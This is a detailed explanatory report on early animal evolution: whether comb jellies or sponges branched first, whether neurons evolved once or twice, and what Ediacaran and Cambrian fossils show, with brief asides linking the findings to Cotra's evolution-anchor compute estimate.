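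He proposed testing whether genes that are on the same chromosome in the animals are also together in a single-celled relative more often than expected by chance. Some groups pass easily. In one case, 27 genes that are together in the animals all have counterparts in *Capsaspora*, and 15 of these are on a single chromosome, compared with about three expected by chance. A fusion counts as evidence only if both of the groups that fused pass, and most of the pairs did not.

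| Fusion, by the team's label | Mixed in sponges? | Single-celled relatives with which both groups pass Copley's test |
|---|---|---|
| C1, F and L | Yes | Neither |
| N | Yes | Choanoflagellate only |
| A1a and G | No | Choanoflagellate and *Capsaspora* |
| Ea | No | Neither |

Of the four fusions with mixing, only N survives, and it is complicated by the fact that the two N groups are apart in the choanoflagellate but together in *Capsaspora*. Schultz and colleagues attribute this to a separate fusion in *Capsaspora*, where the genes are not fully mixed. Copley objects that the genes of A1a and G are not substantially mixed in sponges either, so those fusions could also have happened separately. In glass sponges, the two A1a groups are mostly on different chromosomes.

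He also cites two marine worms in which the same two chromosomes fused and mixed independently. Researchers could recognise the coincidence only because they already knew how the worms were related.

Copley's analysis weakens the evidence that comb jellies branched off first, but it isn't evidence that sponges did. A group that fails his test may still be real, because the test has little power with such small groups. Both his test and the original one missed two pairs of neighbouring genes that he found have almost certainly stayed together since before animals evolved. The three remaining fusions still favour comb jellies, although Copley suspects that this result is also biased. In one of the original team's checks, shuffled data sometimes favoured comb jellies but never sponges.

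Darrin Schultz, the study's first author, stands by it, according to Scientific American. Spang and Pisani agree with Copley and think chromosome fusions are no more reliable than other kinds of data. Davide Pisani also led the 2015 sponge-first reply, so he is not neutral, but the statistical point is sound.

### The retracted sponge-first paper

In November 2025, a month before Copley's paper appeared, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree* in Science. They tried to avoid the dispute over models by using only genes that gave the same answer under two methods. They ran 785 tests on new and existing data. Of these, 490 (62%) significantly favoured sponges as the first branch, 295 were inconclusive, and none favoured comb jellies.

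In *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, Dunn, Zhou and colleagues focused on Steenwyk and King's main data set of 869 genes from 100 species. Steenwyk and King had scored 82 of the genes as consistently sponge-first and 6 as consistently comb-jelly-first. But when Dunn's team built a tree from only those 82 genes, it put comb jellies first. They also found that 45 of the 82 lacked sequences from comb jellies, outgroups or both, and so could not be used to determine which animals branched off first.

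Dunn's team traced the result to two errors, one in each method. The first method takes four species at a time and checks how a gene groups them. A set of two sponges and two bilaterians contains no information about the first split, but Steenwyk and King's analysis could count it as support for sponges branching first. They compared each set with simplified versions of the two trees. The comb-jelly-first version put sponges in the same group as the other animals, so a gene that separated the sponges from the bilaterians could not match it. The sponge-first version gave sponges their own group, so the same gene did match. Sets with two comb jellies produced the opposite bias, but there were fewer of them because the data included 29 sponges, which make 406 possible pairs, and only 13 comb jellies, which make 78.

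In the second method, a program takes two complete trees and calculates how much better each gene fits one than the other. Steenwyk and King gave it two trees with most of the branching order blank, and skipped the step of filling it in. The differences in fit (measured on a logarithmic scale) were in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a single gene usually gives a difference of less than ten.

After correcting both errors, Dunn and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on 544 genes. Of these, 370 supported comb jellies branching off first and 174 supported sponges. A tree built from all 544 genes gave strong support for comb jellies.

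"We definitely screwed up," King told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted. Both authors asked *Science* to withdraw the paper, and the retraction appeared on 5 February 2026. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, cites the same two problems and writes that the results are "no longer reliable". Copies of the abstract still circulate with its claim of "compelling evidence" for sponges, and articles from the three months before the retraction present the finding as valid. The 490 tests no longer count as evidence for either side.

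The corrected figures support comb jellies branching off first, but they are weaker evidence than a majority of more than two to one suggests. Dunn and colleagues built their trees with the C60 model that Steenwyk and King had used. If C60 is still prone to long-branch attraction, it could bias hundreds of genes in the same direction, and their agreement would not be independent evidence. The corrected analysis also covers only the main data set, although the team says the same errors affect the others. Several team members, including Dunn and two of Schultz's co-authors, also have a stake in the outcome.

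### Where the balance lies

Comb jellies are somewhat more likely than sponges to have branched off first. Without the Steenwyk and King paper, the sponge-first case rests on gene content and on sequence analyses that use recoding or very complex models. Its supporters have shown that long-branch attraction could produce a false comb-jelly-first tree, but not that it did. More sequence analyses support comb-jelly-first, though they could share a bias. Chromosome fusions also support it, and they don't depend on models of amino acid change. Even after Copley's corrections, no known fusion supports sponge-first.

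Spang and Pisani call the discussion "far from closed", and Schultz thinks it could take decades to settle. Rokas wants more genomes, because biologists have sequenced very few comb jellies and sponges. New genomes would also test the chromosome argument. The sponges that show the four mixed fusions are all from one class, the demosponges. Schultz and colleagues predict that other sponges will have the fusions too, if all sponges form a single branch of the family tree. The glass sponge they sequenced was little help in testing this because its chromosomes were too rearranged.

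## Did neurons evolve once or twice?

For more than a century, hardly any zoologists doubted that all neurons descend from one ancestral type. The first comb jelly genomes changed that, because they lacked many of the genes that other animals use in their neurons. Some biologists concluded that comb jellies evolved neurons separately. Knowing whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first from the other animals would not settle the question, because neurons could have evolved once or twice in either case (Moroz and Kohn, 2016, *Independent origins of neurons and synapses*). The branching order mainly affects how many lineages must have lost their neurons.

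### The genes and transmitters that comb jellies lack

Moroz, Kocot and colleagues (2014) sequenced the genome of a comb jelly, the Pacific sea gooseberry (*Pleurobrachia bachei*). In *The Ctenophore Genome and the Evolutionary Origins of Neural Systems*, they compared its roughly 19,500 genes, and the active genes of ten other comb jellies, with those of other animals. Comb jellies lacked many of the genes that steer cells towards becoming neurons, including neurogenin, NeuroD and achaete-scute. They also lacked neuroligin, which helps to join the two sides of a synapse. They did have elav and musashi, which biologists often use as markers of neurons, but these genes were not active in their neurons.

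Comb jellies also use different chemical messengers. The team looked for the genes needed to make and detect the usual neurotransmitters, searched comb jelly tissue for traces of them, and applied them to living muscle cells. They concluded that comb jellies do not signal with serotonin, acetylcholine, dopamine, noradrenaline, adrenaline, octopamine, histamine or glycine. But glutamate made muscle cells contract at a ten-millionth of a mole per litre, while the other classical transmitters had no effect at 50,000 times that concentration. Comb jellies also contain GABA, but it is found in their muscles and may only be a by-product of breaking down glutamate.

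If neurons evolved only once, the ancestors of comb jellies had neurons and later replaced much of those neurons' chemistry. Moroz and Kohn see no reason why natural selection would favour this in an active predator. They think comb jellies more likely evolved their own neurons from secretory cells, using genes and chemical messengers those cells already had.

*The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* (Jékely, Paps and Nielsen, 2015) argues that the list of missing genes is weaker evidence for two origins than it looks. Neurogenin and NeuroD are known only from bilaterians, so one wouldn't expect to find them in comb jellies even if all neurons had a common origin. Some of the transmitters may also be present in species that Moroz's team did not test as thoroughly. Earlier drug experiments suggested that acetylcholine and adrenaline help control light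 flashes in some comb jellies, and one species has a gene for the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine.

An animal may also lack a gene because its ancestors lost it. Placozoans, for example, have no microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. Sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians all have them, so placozoans must have lost theirs. Comb jellies lack them too. If sponges branched off first, comb jellies also lost them, but if comb jellies branched off first, they may never have had any. Many of the missing neural genes are ambiguous in the same way. Schultz and colleagues, who favour the comb-jelly-first tree, think the simplest explanation is that these genes arose after comb jellies branched off, but they add that animals have often lost genes.

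Comparing eleven comb jelly species provides limited evidence against gene loss, because living comb jellies may all be fairly close relatives. Jékely and colleagues cite an estimate that their last common ancestor lived as recently as 66 Ma. If that is roughly right, early comb jellies had hundreds of millions of years to lose genes before the living species began to diverge, and all eleven would have inherited the same losses.

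### A nerve net fused into one network

In the late nineteenth century, the anatomists Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal disagreed about whether nervous systems were continuous networks, as Golgi thought, or made of separate cells, as Cajal thought. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906. In the 1950s, electron microscopes revealed the gaps between neurons that Cajal's view required.

The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, or sea walnut, has a nerve net closer to the continuous network Golgi proposed. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues froze day-old animals under high pressure to preserve the cell membranes. They then cut away one thin slice at a time, photographed each exposed surface with an electron microscope, and reconstructed the cells in three dimensions. Their main data set contained five neurons from the net beneath the skin,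 six from the jelly inside the body, and several sensory cells. The five net neurons shared one continuous outer membrane, and the team found no synapses between them.

A second experiment supported the idea that the nerve net's membrane is continuous. The researchers injected one cell of each two-cell embryo with a fluorescent dye that spreads through membranes. As the embryo grew, the dye stayed in one half of the body, except in the nerve net, where it reached cell bodies throughout the animal.

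The comb jelly's fused nerve net is weak evidence that neurons evolved twice, though it's often cited as such because no other animal is known for certain to have a whole net like it. Separate neurons could have fused later in comb jelly evolution. Neurites (the thin extensions of neurons) commonly fuse during development in other animals. Biologists have also reported a fused nerve net in *Velella*, a floating colonial cnidarian, although nobody has confirmed it with an electron microscope. If the report is correct, a fused net evolved in a group whose other members have separate neurons. Burkhardt and colleagues are also cautious. They studied one species at an early stage of life and describe its nervous system as a mosaic in which some parts may be new and others old but heavily modified.

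### Where comb jellies have synapses

Comb jellies do have synapses, even though their nerve net is fused. The same study found that some sensory cells form synapses on the net, and that the net forms synapses on the cells that bear the beating combs. Other sensory cells bypass the net and connect directly to comb cells. The study found no synapses between the net's own neurons.

Comb jelly synapses look unusual. On the sending side, a row of vesicles lies against the membrane, with a flat internal sac behind it and a mitochondrion (the cell's energy supplier) behind that. The receiving side has little or no sign of the dense scaffold that many other animals have.

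Two studies from 2026 found many more synapses in the aboral organ, which senses gravity and sits at the opposite end from the mouth. Four clusters of balancer cells in this organ support a small weight on their cilia. When the animal tilts, the weight presses harder on some cilia than on others, which changes how fast they beat. This changes the beating of the comb rows and turns the animal.

*The 3D architecture of the ctenophore aboral organ* (Ferraioli, Digel and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the aboral organ of a day-old *Mnemiopsis* and checks the details against four more sets of images. The team counted 890 cells of 17 types. Around the organ, the nerve net becomes a much denser mesh, and it forms synapses on the balancer cells and on the "bridge" cells that arch between them. Several other cell types are packed with vesicles but have no synapses, so they probably release messengers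 into the surrounding tissue. The dense mesh could indicate heavier signalling, but the team acknowledges that it might only follow the outlines of smaller, more tightly packed cells.

Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, mapped the connections in a five-day-old comb jelly. They traced 1,011 cells, 905 of them in the statocyst, through 620 slices, each 50 nanometres thick. They found 396 synapses, of which 352 came from three large neurons with two to five nuclei each. One of these neurons spans the whole statocyst, and the other two cover half each. The three form synapses on one another, and the largest also forms synapses on itself. So comb jellies also have synapses between neurons, although not in the nerve net that Burkhardt's team studied.

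The two teams disagree about what these neurons are. Ferraioli and colleagues describe a condensed part of the body's nerve net, while Jokura and colleagues think they have found a second type of fused neuron. Jokura's team suggests that the two may separate only as the animal grows, or that the difference may arise because such thin neurites are hard to trace.

Jokura and colleagues also filmed balancer cilia at 100 frames per second. Clusters connected to the same small neuron stopped at the same time, while clusters connected to different ones could stop more than two seconds apart. All four then started beating again almost simultaneously, which fits with the large neuron being connected to all of them. The balancer cells have no synapses back onto the neurons, so the team thinks the network coordinates the cilia instead of relaying signals about tilt. They did not record from the neurons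 or disable them, so the evidence is indirect.

Because Cotra's compute rate is based on synapses, these findings mean that comb jellies belong in the evolution anchor's count.

Ferraioli and colleagues argue that the comb jelly's aboral organ evolved separately, but neither study shows that comb jelly neurons did. Cnidarian and bilaterian larvae often have a sensory organ in a similar position, and the team checked whether four kinds of regulatory gene that help form it were also active in the comb jelly organ. Only one of them, FoxJ1, was active there. It is older than animals and seems to help make cilia, so it would be active in almost any organ covered with them. In the University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain*, Pawel Burkhardt says that evolution "seems to have invented centralized nervous systems more than once". That could be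 true even if every animal with a nervous system inherited its neurons from the same ancestor.

Similar wiring is not good evidence of common ancestry either. Jokura and colleagues point out that the larva of a marine worm, *Platynereis*, also has some neurons that stop its cilia and others that restart them. They think the circuits in the two animals evolved independently.

### The evidence from neuropeptides

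The best-known recent argument for a single origin comes from neuropeptides, the peptides that neurons release as messengers. In *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons*, Hayakawa, Guzman and colleagues (2022) extracted short peptides from a comb jelly, a sea anemone and a freshwater sponge, and looked for ones with an amide group at one end, as many neuropeptides have. They found such peptides from 13 precursor proteins in the comb jelly and 15 in the anemone, but none in the sponge.

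Using antibodies, the team found three of the comb jelly peptides in neurons of the nerve net. They also synthesized some of the peptides and added them to the water around comb jelly larvae. One peptide made the larvae open their mouths and contract some of their internal canals, but a peptide with the same amino acids in reverse order did not. The peptides therefore seem to act as signals.

Comb jellies and cnidarians share the machinery for handling peptides, but not the peptides themselves, whose sequences show no detectable similarity. In both groups, peptide-releasing cells switch on genes for cutting peptides out of longer proteins, adding an amide group, releasing the finished peptides and breaking them down afterwards. The cells also use some of the same families of regulatory genes. Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that peptide-releasing cells probably evolved only once.

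The lack of similar sequences is weak evidence against that conclusion. Often only a few of a neuropeptide's amino acids stay the same over long periods, so related peptides can become unrecognisable as relatives. *Large-scale deorphanization of Nematostella vectensis neuropeptide G protein-coupled receptors* (2024) found that cnidarians and bilaterians expanded their peptide systems independently. If different peptides were enough to show separate origins, cnidarian and bilaterian neurons would also have separate origins, but most biologists consider them homologous.

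A larger problem is that peptide-releasing cells need not be neurons. Placozoans have such cells but no neurons. Hayakawa's team found much of the same machinery in the digestive and skin cells of comb jellies, and sponges have the enzyme that adds the amide. The team suggests that the first neurons evolved from digestive cells, which already made protein-cutting enzymes and released them on demand. But comb jellies and the ancestors of cnidarians could have evolved neurons from such cells separately. Najle and colleagues found that comb jelly neurons lack most of the gene activity that placozoan peptide-releasing cells share with cnidarian and bilaterian neurons, so a recent common origin is harder to defend.

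Genes absent from both sponges and placozoans might be better evidence. One candidate is the innexin family, which comb jellies share with cnidarians and bilaterians. Innexins form gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells. These can serve as electrical synapses, but they also connect cells that are not neurons. Burkhardt and colleagues saw gap junctions in the combs but none between neurons of the nerve net, and an earlier survey had found no innexin activity in the net's cell bodies. The common ancestor may have had innexins without using them in neurons.

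### Could sponges and placozoans have lost their neurons?

Most studies suggest that placozoans, which have no neurons, branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated. If so, and neurons evolved only once, at least one lineage must have lost them. If comb jellies branched off from other animals first, a single origin requires three events (one gain, then losses in sponges and placozoans), while a double origin requires two gains. If sponges branched off first, both views require two events, because a single origin then requires one gain and one loss, in placozoans.

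The number of gains and losses changes if placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians. Assuming that cnidarian and bilaterian neurons are homologous, placozoans would then have lost their neurons whether or not comb jellies evolved theirs separately. A single origin and a double origin would each require a total of three gains and losses on a comb-jelly-first tree, while a single origin would require fewer than a double origin on a sponge-first tree.

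Such counts help only if losing neurons is about as likely as evolving them. Jékely and colleagues knew of only two groups that had completely lost a nervous system. One is the myxozoans, tiny parasites that descend from cnidarians and have no trace of neurons. The other is the rhizocephalans, barnacles that parasitize other crustaceans. The adults have no nervous system, but the free-swimming larvae have a normal one.

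Both examples show that loss is possible, but neither is much like a sponge or a placozoan. A parasite can live off its host without having to find food or escape predators, and Moroz and Kohn know of no free-living lineage that has lost its neurons. Placozoans crawl and change their movements when they detect food. Many sponge larvae swim and steer by light, using a ring of pigmented cells with no neurons connecting them. If the ancestors of sponges and placozoans had neurons, these lineages must have replaced them with other ways of coordinating their bodies, or kept older ways that still worked.

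That makes it unlikely that both lineages lost a complex nervous system. It is weaker evidence against the loss of a few simple neurons, which might have been little better than the chemical signals they supplemented. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (2026) also mentions the possibility that sponges and placozoans still have descendants of these cells that are no longer recognisable as neurons.

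### A simple precursor with two complex descendants

Jékely and colleagues prefer the sponge-first tree and a single origin of neurons. They think that if comb jellies branched off first, however, the common ancestor of animals had a few types of "protoneuron". Comb jellies would have evolved one complex nervous system from these cells, and the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians another, while sponges and placozoans lost or simplified the cells.

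Losing a few cell types is much more plausible than losing a whole nervous system. Birds have lost the cells that make dentine in teeth, and the comb jelly *Beroe* has lost the sticky cells that its relatives use to catch prey. Jékely and colleagues compare their proposal to the evolution of eyes, in which several lineages independently evolved complex eyes from light-sensitive cells and pigment cells inherited from a common ancestor.

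Whether this counts as one origin or two depends on what protoneurons could do. Jékely and colleagues imagine that protoneurons already communicated through a mixture of peptides, synapses and electrical signals. If so, they were neurons by the definition that requires synapses, and the compromise is a single origin followed by a lot of change. If they only released peptides into the surrounding tissue, as the cells of placozoans do, then true neurons evolved twice.

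The evidence from synapses weakly favours two origins. Comb jellies have five of the core proteins that other animals use on the sending side of a synapse, but at least two of these also occur in placozoans, which have no synapses. On the receiving side, comb jellies lack neuroligin and have no obvious scaffold. This pattern fits either an ancestor that could release messengers but had no synapses, or one with simple synapses that comb jellies later modified. Adrian Horridge argued in 1974 that physical constraints could make synapses look alike even if they evolved separately, so their broad resemblance doesn't establish a single origin.

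Neurons seem slightly more likely to have evolved twice than once, mainly because comb jellies probably branched off from other animals first, in which case a single origin would require two free-living lineages to have lost their neurons. This difference in likelihood would disappear if sponges branched off first or if the ancestral neurons were simple enough to lose easily.

### Why biologists treat cnidarian and bilaterian neurons as homologous

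Biologists agree much more about the origin of neurons in cnidarians and bilaterians. The two groups are close relatives and both have neurons, so a single origin is the simplest explanation, unless placozoans turn out to belong between them.

Cnidarians and bilaterians also build their neurons in similar ways. *How Single-Cell Transcriptomics of Hydractinia Is Informing the Evolution of Cnidarian Sensory Systems* (2025) reports that both groups of probable neurons in *Hydractinia*, a small colonial cnidarian, switch on elav, as neurons in many bilaterians do. Comb jelly neurons do not switch it on. In the sea anemone *Nematostella*, nervous system development depends on a gene of the SoxB family, which also helps form neurons in bilaterians. Speakers at a September 2025 meeting, summarised in *International workshop report on "Animal resilience and organismal response to environmental change"*,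 described further similarities to bilaterians in how *Nematostella* produces and arranges its neurons. Cnidarians and bilaterians also share the 55 neuronal genes that Najle and colleagues traced to their common ancestor.

None of these similarities would be enough alone, but together they are hard to explain without a common ancestor that had neurons. Even Moroz and Romanova, who argue that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, describe neural cells as arising in the common ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians. Different types of neuron in the two groups could still have different sources. Detlev Arendt has suggested that one early animal had two nerve nets, in which case both groups would still have inherited neurons from a common ancestor.

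### Which branch points limit the date?

If lineages inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, neurons evolved before those lineages split, so the split sets the latest possible date. The earliest possible date is less certain because it depends on which relatives without neurons never had them and which lost them. The table assumes that placozoans branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated, and that only the lineages in the last column lost neurons.

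| Tree | Origins | First neuron in any animal | First neuron in human ancestry | Lineages that lost neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comb-jelly-first | One | After animals split from choanoflagellates and before comb jellies branched off | The same neuron | Sponges and placozoans |
| Comb-jelly-first | Two | After comb jellies branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split | After placozoans branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split | None |
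| Sponge-first | One | After sponges branched off and before comb jellies did | The same neuron | Placozoans |
| Sponge-first | Two | After comb jellies branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split | After placozoans branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split | None |

In the two rows where neurons evolved twice, the first animal neuron could have appeared in either lineage. Comb jellies might have evolved neurons long before or long after our ancestors did.

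If placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians, they lost their neurons in all four cases. In that case, if neurons evolved twice, the first neurons in human ancestry could be as old as the split from sponges (if comb jellies branched off first) or the split from comb jellies (if sponges branched off first).

The order of the first two branches barely changes the latest possible date for neurons, because the branches may have been less than five million years apart. The order matters more for the earliest possible date if neurons evolved only once. If sponges branched off first, neurons had to evolve between the two branchings, unless sponges lost them too. If comb jellies branched off first, neurons could have evolved at any time after animals split from choanoflagellates, perhaps long before the last common ancestor of living animals.

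## What do fossils show about the earliest nervous systems?

Fossils can show that neurons had evolved by a certain time, but not that neurons were absent before then. If a rock 560 million years old contains a recognisable cnidarian, then cnidarians and bilaterians had separated by that time. Their common ancestor, which probably had neurons, must be older, but the fossil doesn't show how much older. Molecular clocks, which use fossils for calibration, date this split much earlier.

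Neurons rot soon after an animal dies and almost never fossilise, so palaeontologists usually infer a nervous system from the shape of the animal's body or the trails it left in mud. The inference is safest when the fossil belongs to a crown group whose living members have neurons, because the group's last common ancestor almost certainly had them too. It is less safe for fossils on a group's stem, since some of those animals may have lived before neurons evolved.

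### How geologists date the fossils, and why gaps mean little

Geologists date volcanic ash in the same rocks as the fossils, because they can't measure the age of such old fossils directly. Ash contains crystals of zircon, which take up uranium but almost no lead as they form. The uranium then decays into lead at a known rate. Half of the most common kind decays in about 4.5 billion years, so a crystal that formed 560 million years ago now has about nine atoms of the resulting lead for every hundred remaining atoms of that uranium. The best measurements are accurate to within a million years. Where there is no ash, geologists match the fossils or the chemistry of the rock to dated rocks elsewhere, and the error can be several times larger.

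The absence of animal fossils from older rocks is weak evidence that there were no animals. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, studied microscopic fossils from the Kheseen Formation in Mongolia, where phosphate minerals preserved ridges less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. None of the fossils is definitely an animal, even though the rocks formed some time between 550 and 526 Ma, when animals were certainly alive elsewhere. The team also points to two sites in South China that are close in age and preserve soft bodies similarly, as thin carbon films. Jiangchuan has many animals, but Miaohe has mostly algae and no certain animals.

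Small worms are especially unlikely to fossilise. Nematodes, on which Cotra based her compute rate, have a very poor marine fossil record. Their oldest known fossils, from a land deposit in Scotland, are about 410 million years old, but the nematode lineage must be more than a hundred million years older.

### Preserved nerves from the Cambrian

The earliest fossils that may preserve nerve tissue are Cambrian. The best known is *Fuxianhuia*, an extinct relative of insects and crustaceans, found at Chengjiang in southwest China. The youngest zircon grains in the Chengjiang mudstone are about 518 million years old, so the fossils can't be much older than that. In 2012 Xiaoya Ma, Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues described a dark stain in the head of one specimen as a three-part brain with nerves running to the eyes, much as in living insects.

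Jianni Liu and colleagues disagreed in 2018, arguing that such stains were films of microbes that had grown inside the decaying animal. Ma's team had by then reported the same outline in several more specimens, which is hard to explain if the shape depended on how microbes spread. The dispute matters for the history of brains but not much for the age of neurons, because *Fuxianhuia* had stalked eyes and jointed limbs and so must have had a nervous system, whether or not any of it was preserved.

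The oldest nerve tissue reported in a comb jelly comes from the House Range in Utah. *Cambrian comb jellies from Utah illuminate the early evolution of nervous and sensory systems* (Parry, Lerosey-Aubril and colleagues, 2021) describes two species, one of which preserves nerves as carbon films. That species, known from a single specimen, has a ring of nerve tissue around its mouth and giant axons (the long output fibres of neurons) along its body. The other shows no fossil nerves, according to Harvard University's *Rare Cambrian fossils from Utah reveal unexpected anatomical complexity in early comb jellies*. The Natural History Museum of Utah dates the range's fossil-bearing rocks to 520 to 500 Ma. Novataxa (2021), a blog about newly named species, reproduces a more precise placement, "most likely" in a stage of the Cambrian that lasted from about 504 to 500 Ma.

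Parry and colleagues conclude that Cambrian comb jellies had more complex nervous systems than living ones. Nearly all living species have a diffuse nerve net, and only one, *Euplokamis*, is known to have nerve tracts arranged like those in the fossil. If the team is right, some oddities of living comb jellies may be recent simplifications. That slightly weakens any argument for two separate origins of neurons that relies on how strange the living nerve net looks. But one specimen can't show what the first comb jelly neurons were like, and this one lived at least 35 million years after the Ediacaran ended.

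### Ediacaran animals from groups that have neurons

For fossils older than 518 Ma, palaeontologists have to infer nervous systems from body shape. Several Ediacaran fossils look like members of groups whose living species have neurons.

| Fossil | Age (Ma) | Where found | Proposed identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mamsetia* | About 565 | Newfoundland | Cnidarian |
| *Auroralumina* | 562–557 | England | Cnidarian |
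| *Haootia* | About 560 | Newfoundland | Cnidarian |
| *Kimberella* | About 555, perhaps as early as 567 | Russia, Australia, Canada | Bilaterian |
| *Dickinsonia* | About 558, perhaps as early as 567 | Russia, Australia, Canada | Animal of uncertain position |
| *Edrathina* | About 551 | Newfoundland | Stem comb jelly |
| Jiangchuan animals | 554–539 | South China | Bilaterians, cnidarians and a comb jelly |

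*Auroralumina* is the strongest case. It is an impression about 20 centimetres long on a rock face in Charnwood Forest, Leicestershire, dated using zircons in the volcanic rocks there. Two stiff goblets branch from a shared base, and at least 30 short tentacles stick out of the better-preserved one. The goblets have sharper edges than the soft fronds on the same surface, so they were probably made of tougher material, like the casings some jellyfish polyps build around their bodies.

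When palaeontologists described *Auroralumina* in 2022, they compared its features with those of living and extinct animals. They placed it on the branch of cnidarians that leads to jellyfish, after its split from the one leading to corals and sea anemones. The placement stayed the same when they assumed that comb jellies were the first animals to branch off. Since both branches of cnidarians have neurons, *Auroralumina* very probably inherited them.

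Only one specimen is known, and sediment hides its lower part. Its describers inferred that the goblets were four-sided from two flattened examples, and they acknowledge that other symmetries are possible. The polyps are also at least ten times as wide as those of most living jellyfish groups. Even so, some cnidarians have both a hard casing with deep corner grooves and a crown of tentacles, a combination that is hard to find in other animals.

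*Haootia* and its close relative *Mamsetia* may preserve the oldest muscles. *Haootia quadriformis n. gen., n. sp., interpreted as a muscular cnidarian impression* (Liu, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) describes bundles of twisted fibres that run up a stalked cup and out into branches at its four corners. Muscle is a good sign of neurons, because every living animal with muscles has neurons, apart from some parasites. But the team that described *Auroralumina* was not persuaded that the fibres were muscle as reconstructed. They pointed out that no living cnidarian could feed with muscles arranged that way, and left *Haootia* out of their analysis.

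*The Palaeobiology of Two Crown Group Cnidarians* (McIlroy, Pasinetti and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the original *Haootia* fossil and concluded that it was a stalked jellyfish with eight arms. The paper moved a second, four-armed specimen to a new genus, *Mamsetia*, dated to about 565 Ma (Wikiwand, *Mamsetia*). Duncan McIlroy was also one of *Haootia*'s original describers, so this isn't independent support. *The dawn of the Phanerozoic* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better support. It reports six smaller fossils from Jiangchuan whose fibres are similar in width and arrangement to *Haootia*'s. Two of *Haootia*'s earlier critics co-wrote the paper, which describes the fibres as inferred muscle.

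*Haootia*'s date is less certain than *Auroralumina*'s. Its estimated age of about 560 million years could be off by several million years, because another fossil site in the same rock formation, elsewhere in Newfoundland, is about 551 million years old.

### Early comb jellies

The Jiangchuan fossils also include a probable comb jelly, known from one specimen 18 millimetres long. It has about seven visible bands with regular crossbars, which look like comb rows. Living comb jellies have eight rows around the whole body, so seven on one side suggests more than eight in total, as in Cambrian species. Li, Wei and colleagues think the fossil shows that comb jellies were already swimming in open water by the end of the Ediacaran. An earlier candidate, *Eoandromeda*, is less convincing because other researchers think it lived on the seabed, where comb rows would have been of little use for swimming.

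McIlroy (2026) proposes an early relative of comb jellies in *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland*. *Edrathina* stood on a broad disc on the sea floor, with at least six stiff, feathery arms rising from a cup. A layer of volcanic ash buried it about 551 million years ago. Although it looks nothing like a living comb jelly, McIlroy links it to the group through stalked Cambrian animals called dinomischids.

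If all neurons have a single origin and comb jellies branched off first, *Edrathina*'s ancestors had neurons. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, *Edrathina* could have lived before that happened, in which case it would give a minimum age for the comb jelly lineage but not for its neurons. The Jiangchuan specimen is better evidence for the age of comb jelly neurons, because it had the structures that those neurons control in living species.

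### *Kimberella* and other bilaterians

Bilaterian fossils would be even better evidence than cnidarian ones, since nearly all bilaterians have a nerve cord or brain. The most famous Ediacaran candidate is *Kimberella*, an oval animal that could grow more than 10 centimetres long. *Developmental processes in Ediacara macrofossils* describes fans of scratch marks beside the fossils, where the animals seem to have scraped up the microbial mats that covered the sea floor. An outer frill may be the edge of a muscular foot, like a snail's. An animal that crawled, reached out and scraped repeatedly almost certainly had neurons and muscles.

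Volcanic ash dates *Kimberella* fossils near Russia's White Sea to about 555 million years ago. In 2026, a team led by Scott Evans of the American Museum of Natural History reported older examples from the Mackenzie Mountains in northwest Canada. Scientific American's *These bizarre fossils represent some of the earliest moving, sexually reproducing life ever discovered* gives their age as 567 million years. According to the museum's *Discovery of New Fossils in Northwest Canada Changes View of Early Animal Evolution*, the site pushes back the origins of animal movement by 5 to 10 million years.

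The Canadian date may be wrong. Evans, Sperling and colleagues wrote in a 2025 conference abstract about the same rocks, *New Ediacaran fossils of the White Sea assemblage from the Blueflower Formation*, that "more geochronology is needed". Lole Durbin and colleagues are also more cautious, and write that *Kimberella*'s range "may extend to" 564.3 Ma. The dates of 567 and 564 Ma differ by about as much as an ordinary dating error, but either would make *Kimberella* older than *Auroralumina*.

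Some palaeontologists still doubt that *Kimberella* was a bilaterian. Li, Wei and colleagues write that before the discoveries at the Jiangchuan site, only four genera of Ediacaran bilaterian were known from body fossils, all of them controversial, including *Kimberella*. Jiangchuan has made it much harder to doubt that some bilaterians existed during the Ediacaran. The site has yielded more than 700 specimens, about 500 of them algae. The most common animal, with 185 specimens, is a worm that anchored itself to the sea floor with a disc and fed with an organ that it could turn inside out. In living animals, turning such an organ inside out requires a kind of muscle found only in bilaterians.

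Four other specimens resemble cambroernids, extinct Cambrian relatives of starfish and acorn worms. If they are cambroernids, the branch of bilaterians that includes vertebrates had already split by 539 Ma. Their tapering tentacles suggest they are not algae, since no known alga has them, though their carbon films are thicker and more cracked than those of the other animals, which makes them a little more like the algae. Ross Anderson, one of the team, thinks similar animals may be missing from other Ediacaran sites because carbon films are rare in rocks of that age (University of Oxford, *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals*, 2026).

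### *Dickinsonia*, an animal that may have had no neurons

*Dickinsonia* was a flat, ribbed oval that could grow more than a metre long. It had no mouth, and it seems to have moved from place to place and absorbed food through its underside. For decades palaeontologists disagreed about whether it was an animal, a lichen, a giant single cell or something with no living relatives.

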